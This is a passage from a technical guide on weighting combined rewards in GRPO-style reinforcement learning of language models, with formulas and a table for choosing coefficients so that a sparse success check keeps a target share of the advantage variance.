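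The simplest solution is to measure before the first optimizer step on a batch, when every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. TRL makes one pass over each batch by default, and Hugging Face notes that the clipped objective then reduces to the plain one. Other runs take several steps per batch. Rhetee and yue-zeng-yue (2026), in *[algo] feat*, the contribution that added GDPO to verl, repeated the tool-calling experiment with a batch size of 512 and minibatches of 128, so each batch had four optimizer steps and clipping could affect the last three.

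To measure later in a batch, the program can use the full advantage to decide which tokens to clip, then apply that decision to every stream, so that the streams' gradients add up exactly to the full gradient. NeMo RL has an option, listed in NVIDIA's *nemo rl.algorithms.grpo*, that limits the size of normalized advantages. Limiting each stream separately would also keep the gradients from adding up, so the program should shrink all parts of a rollout's advantage by the same factor.

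### Choosing coefficients for a target share

Suppose the final check has a standard deviation of 0.3 within groups, the judge's total has a standard deviation of 2, and the two are uncorrelated. The developer wants the final check to account for 80% of the variance under mean-only normalization. For a target share e_s, the required ratio is

w_s / w_d = (σ_d / σ_s) √(e_s / (1 − e_s))

Here the ratio of the coefficients is (2/0.3) × √4, or about 13.3, so coefficients of 1 and 0.075 would work. With equal coefficients, the check's share would have been about 2%.

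Correlation changes the answer. If x is the ratio of the weighted standard deviations, w_s σ_s / (w_d σ_d), the formula for the variance share gives

(1 − e_s) x² + ρ (1 − 2e_s) x − e_s = 0

At ρ = 0 the solution is x = 2, as above. At ρ = 0.3, x is 2.5 and the coefficient ratio rises to about 16.7.

For a reward of 1 or 0, a standard deviation of 0.3 corresponds to a success rate of 10%. At that rate, with groups of eight, separate normalization needs a ratio of only 2.65 for the same target. The next table shows what happens when the success rate changes but the coefficients don't. The last column shows the highest share that any positive coefficients could give the final check under GRPO, assuming the judge's scores vary in every group.

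| Success rate | Check's share, mean-only | Check's share, separate normalization | Highest possible share under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31% | 35% | 8% |
| 10% | 80% | 80% | 57% |
| 30% | 90% | 87% | 94% |
| 50% | 92% | 87% | 99% |
| 90% | 80% | 80% | 57% |
| 99% | 31% | 35% | 8% |

Under GRPO, the check cannot reach the target of 80% of the squared advantage at a success rate of 10%, because 43% of groups are uniform and the judge's scores alone determine the advantages in those groups. Coefficients of 1 and 0.075 would give the check about half of the squared advantage. To reach 80%, the developer would have to change the normalization, drop the uniform groups or choose prompts with more mixed results.

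Separate normalization hardly reduces the drift in this example, because the number of mixed groups still changes.

To keep the share at 80% under mean-only normalization, the developer would need a ratio of 40 at a 1% success rate and 8 at 50%. If the developer recomputed the ratio after every batch, its changes would mostly be noise when successes are rare. At a 1% success rate, a batch of 512 rollouts contains about five successes, so the estimated variance is typically off by about 45%. Averaging over 20 batches reduces the error to about 10%.

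A developer might therefore wait at least 20 batches between updates to the coefficients, and recompute them only when the share has left a chosen range, such as 70% to 90%. This is a manual form of adaptive weighting, and it changes how many judge points one success is worth. An upper limit on w_s/w_d keeps that exchange rate reasonable, even when successes disappear and the ratio would otherwise grow without bound.

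After each change, the developer should measure the gradients again. An easy dense reward can have 20% of the variance but most of the gradient, in which case the developer has to lower its coefficient further than the variance calculation suggests. If the dense reward's share of the gradient is negative, its gradient points against the combined update, and making the reward conditional on success may be better than reducing its coefficient.
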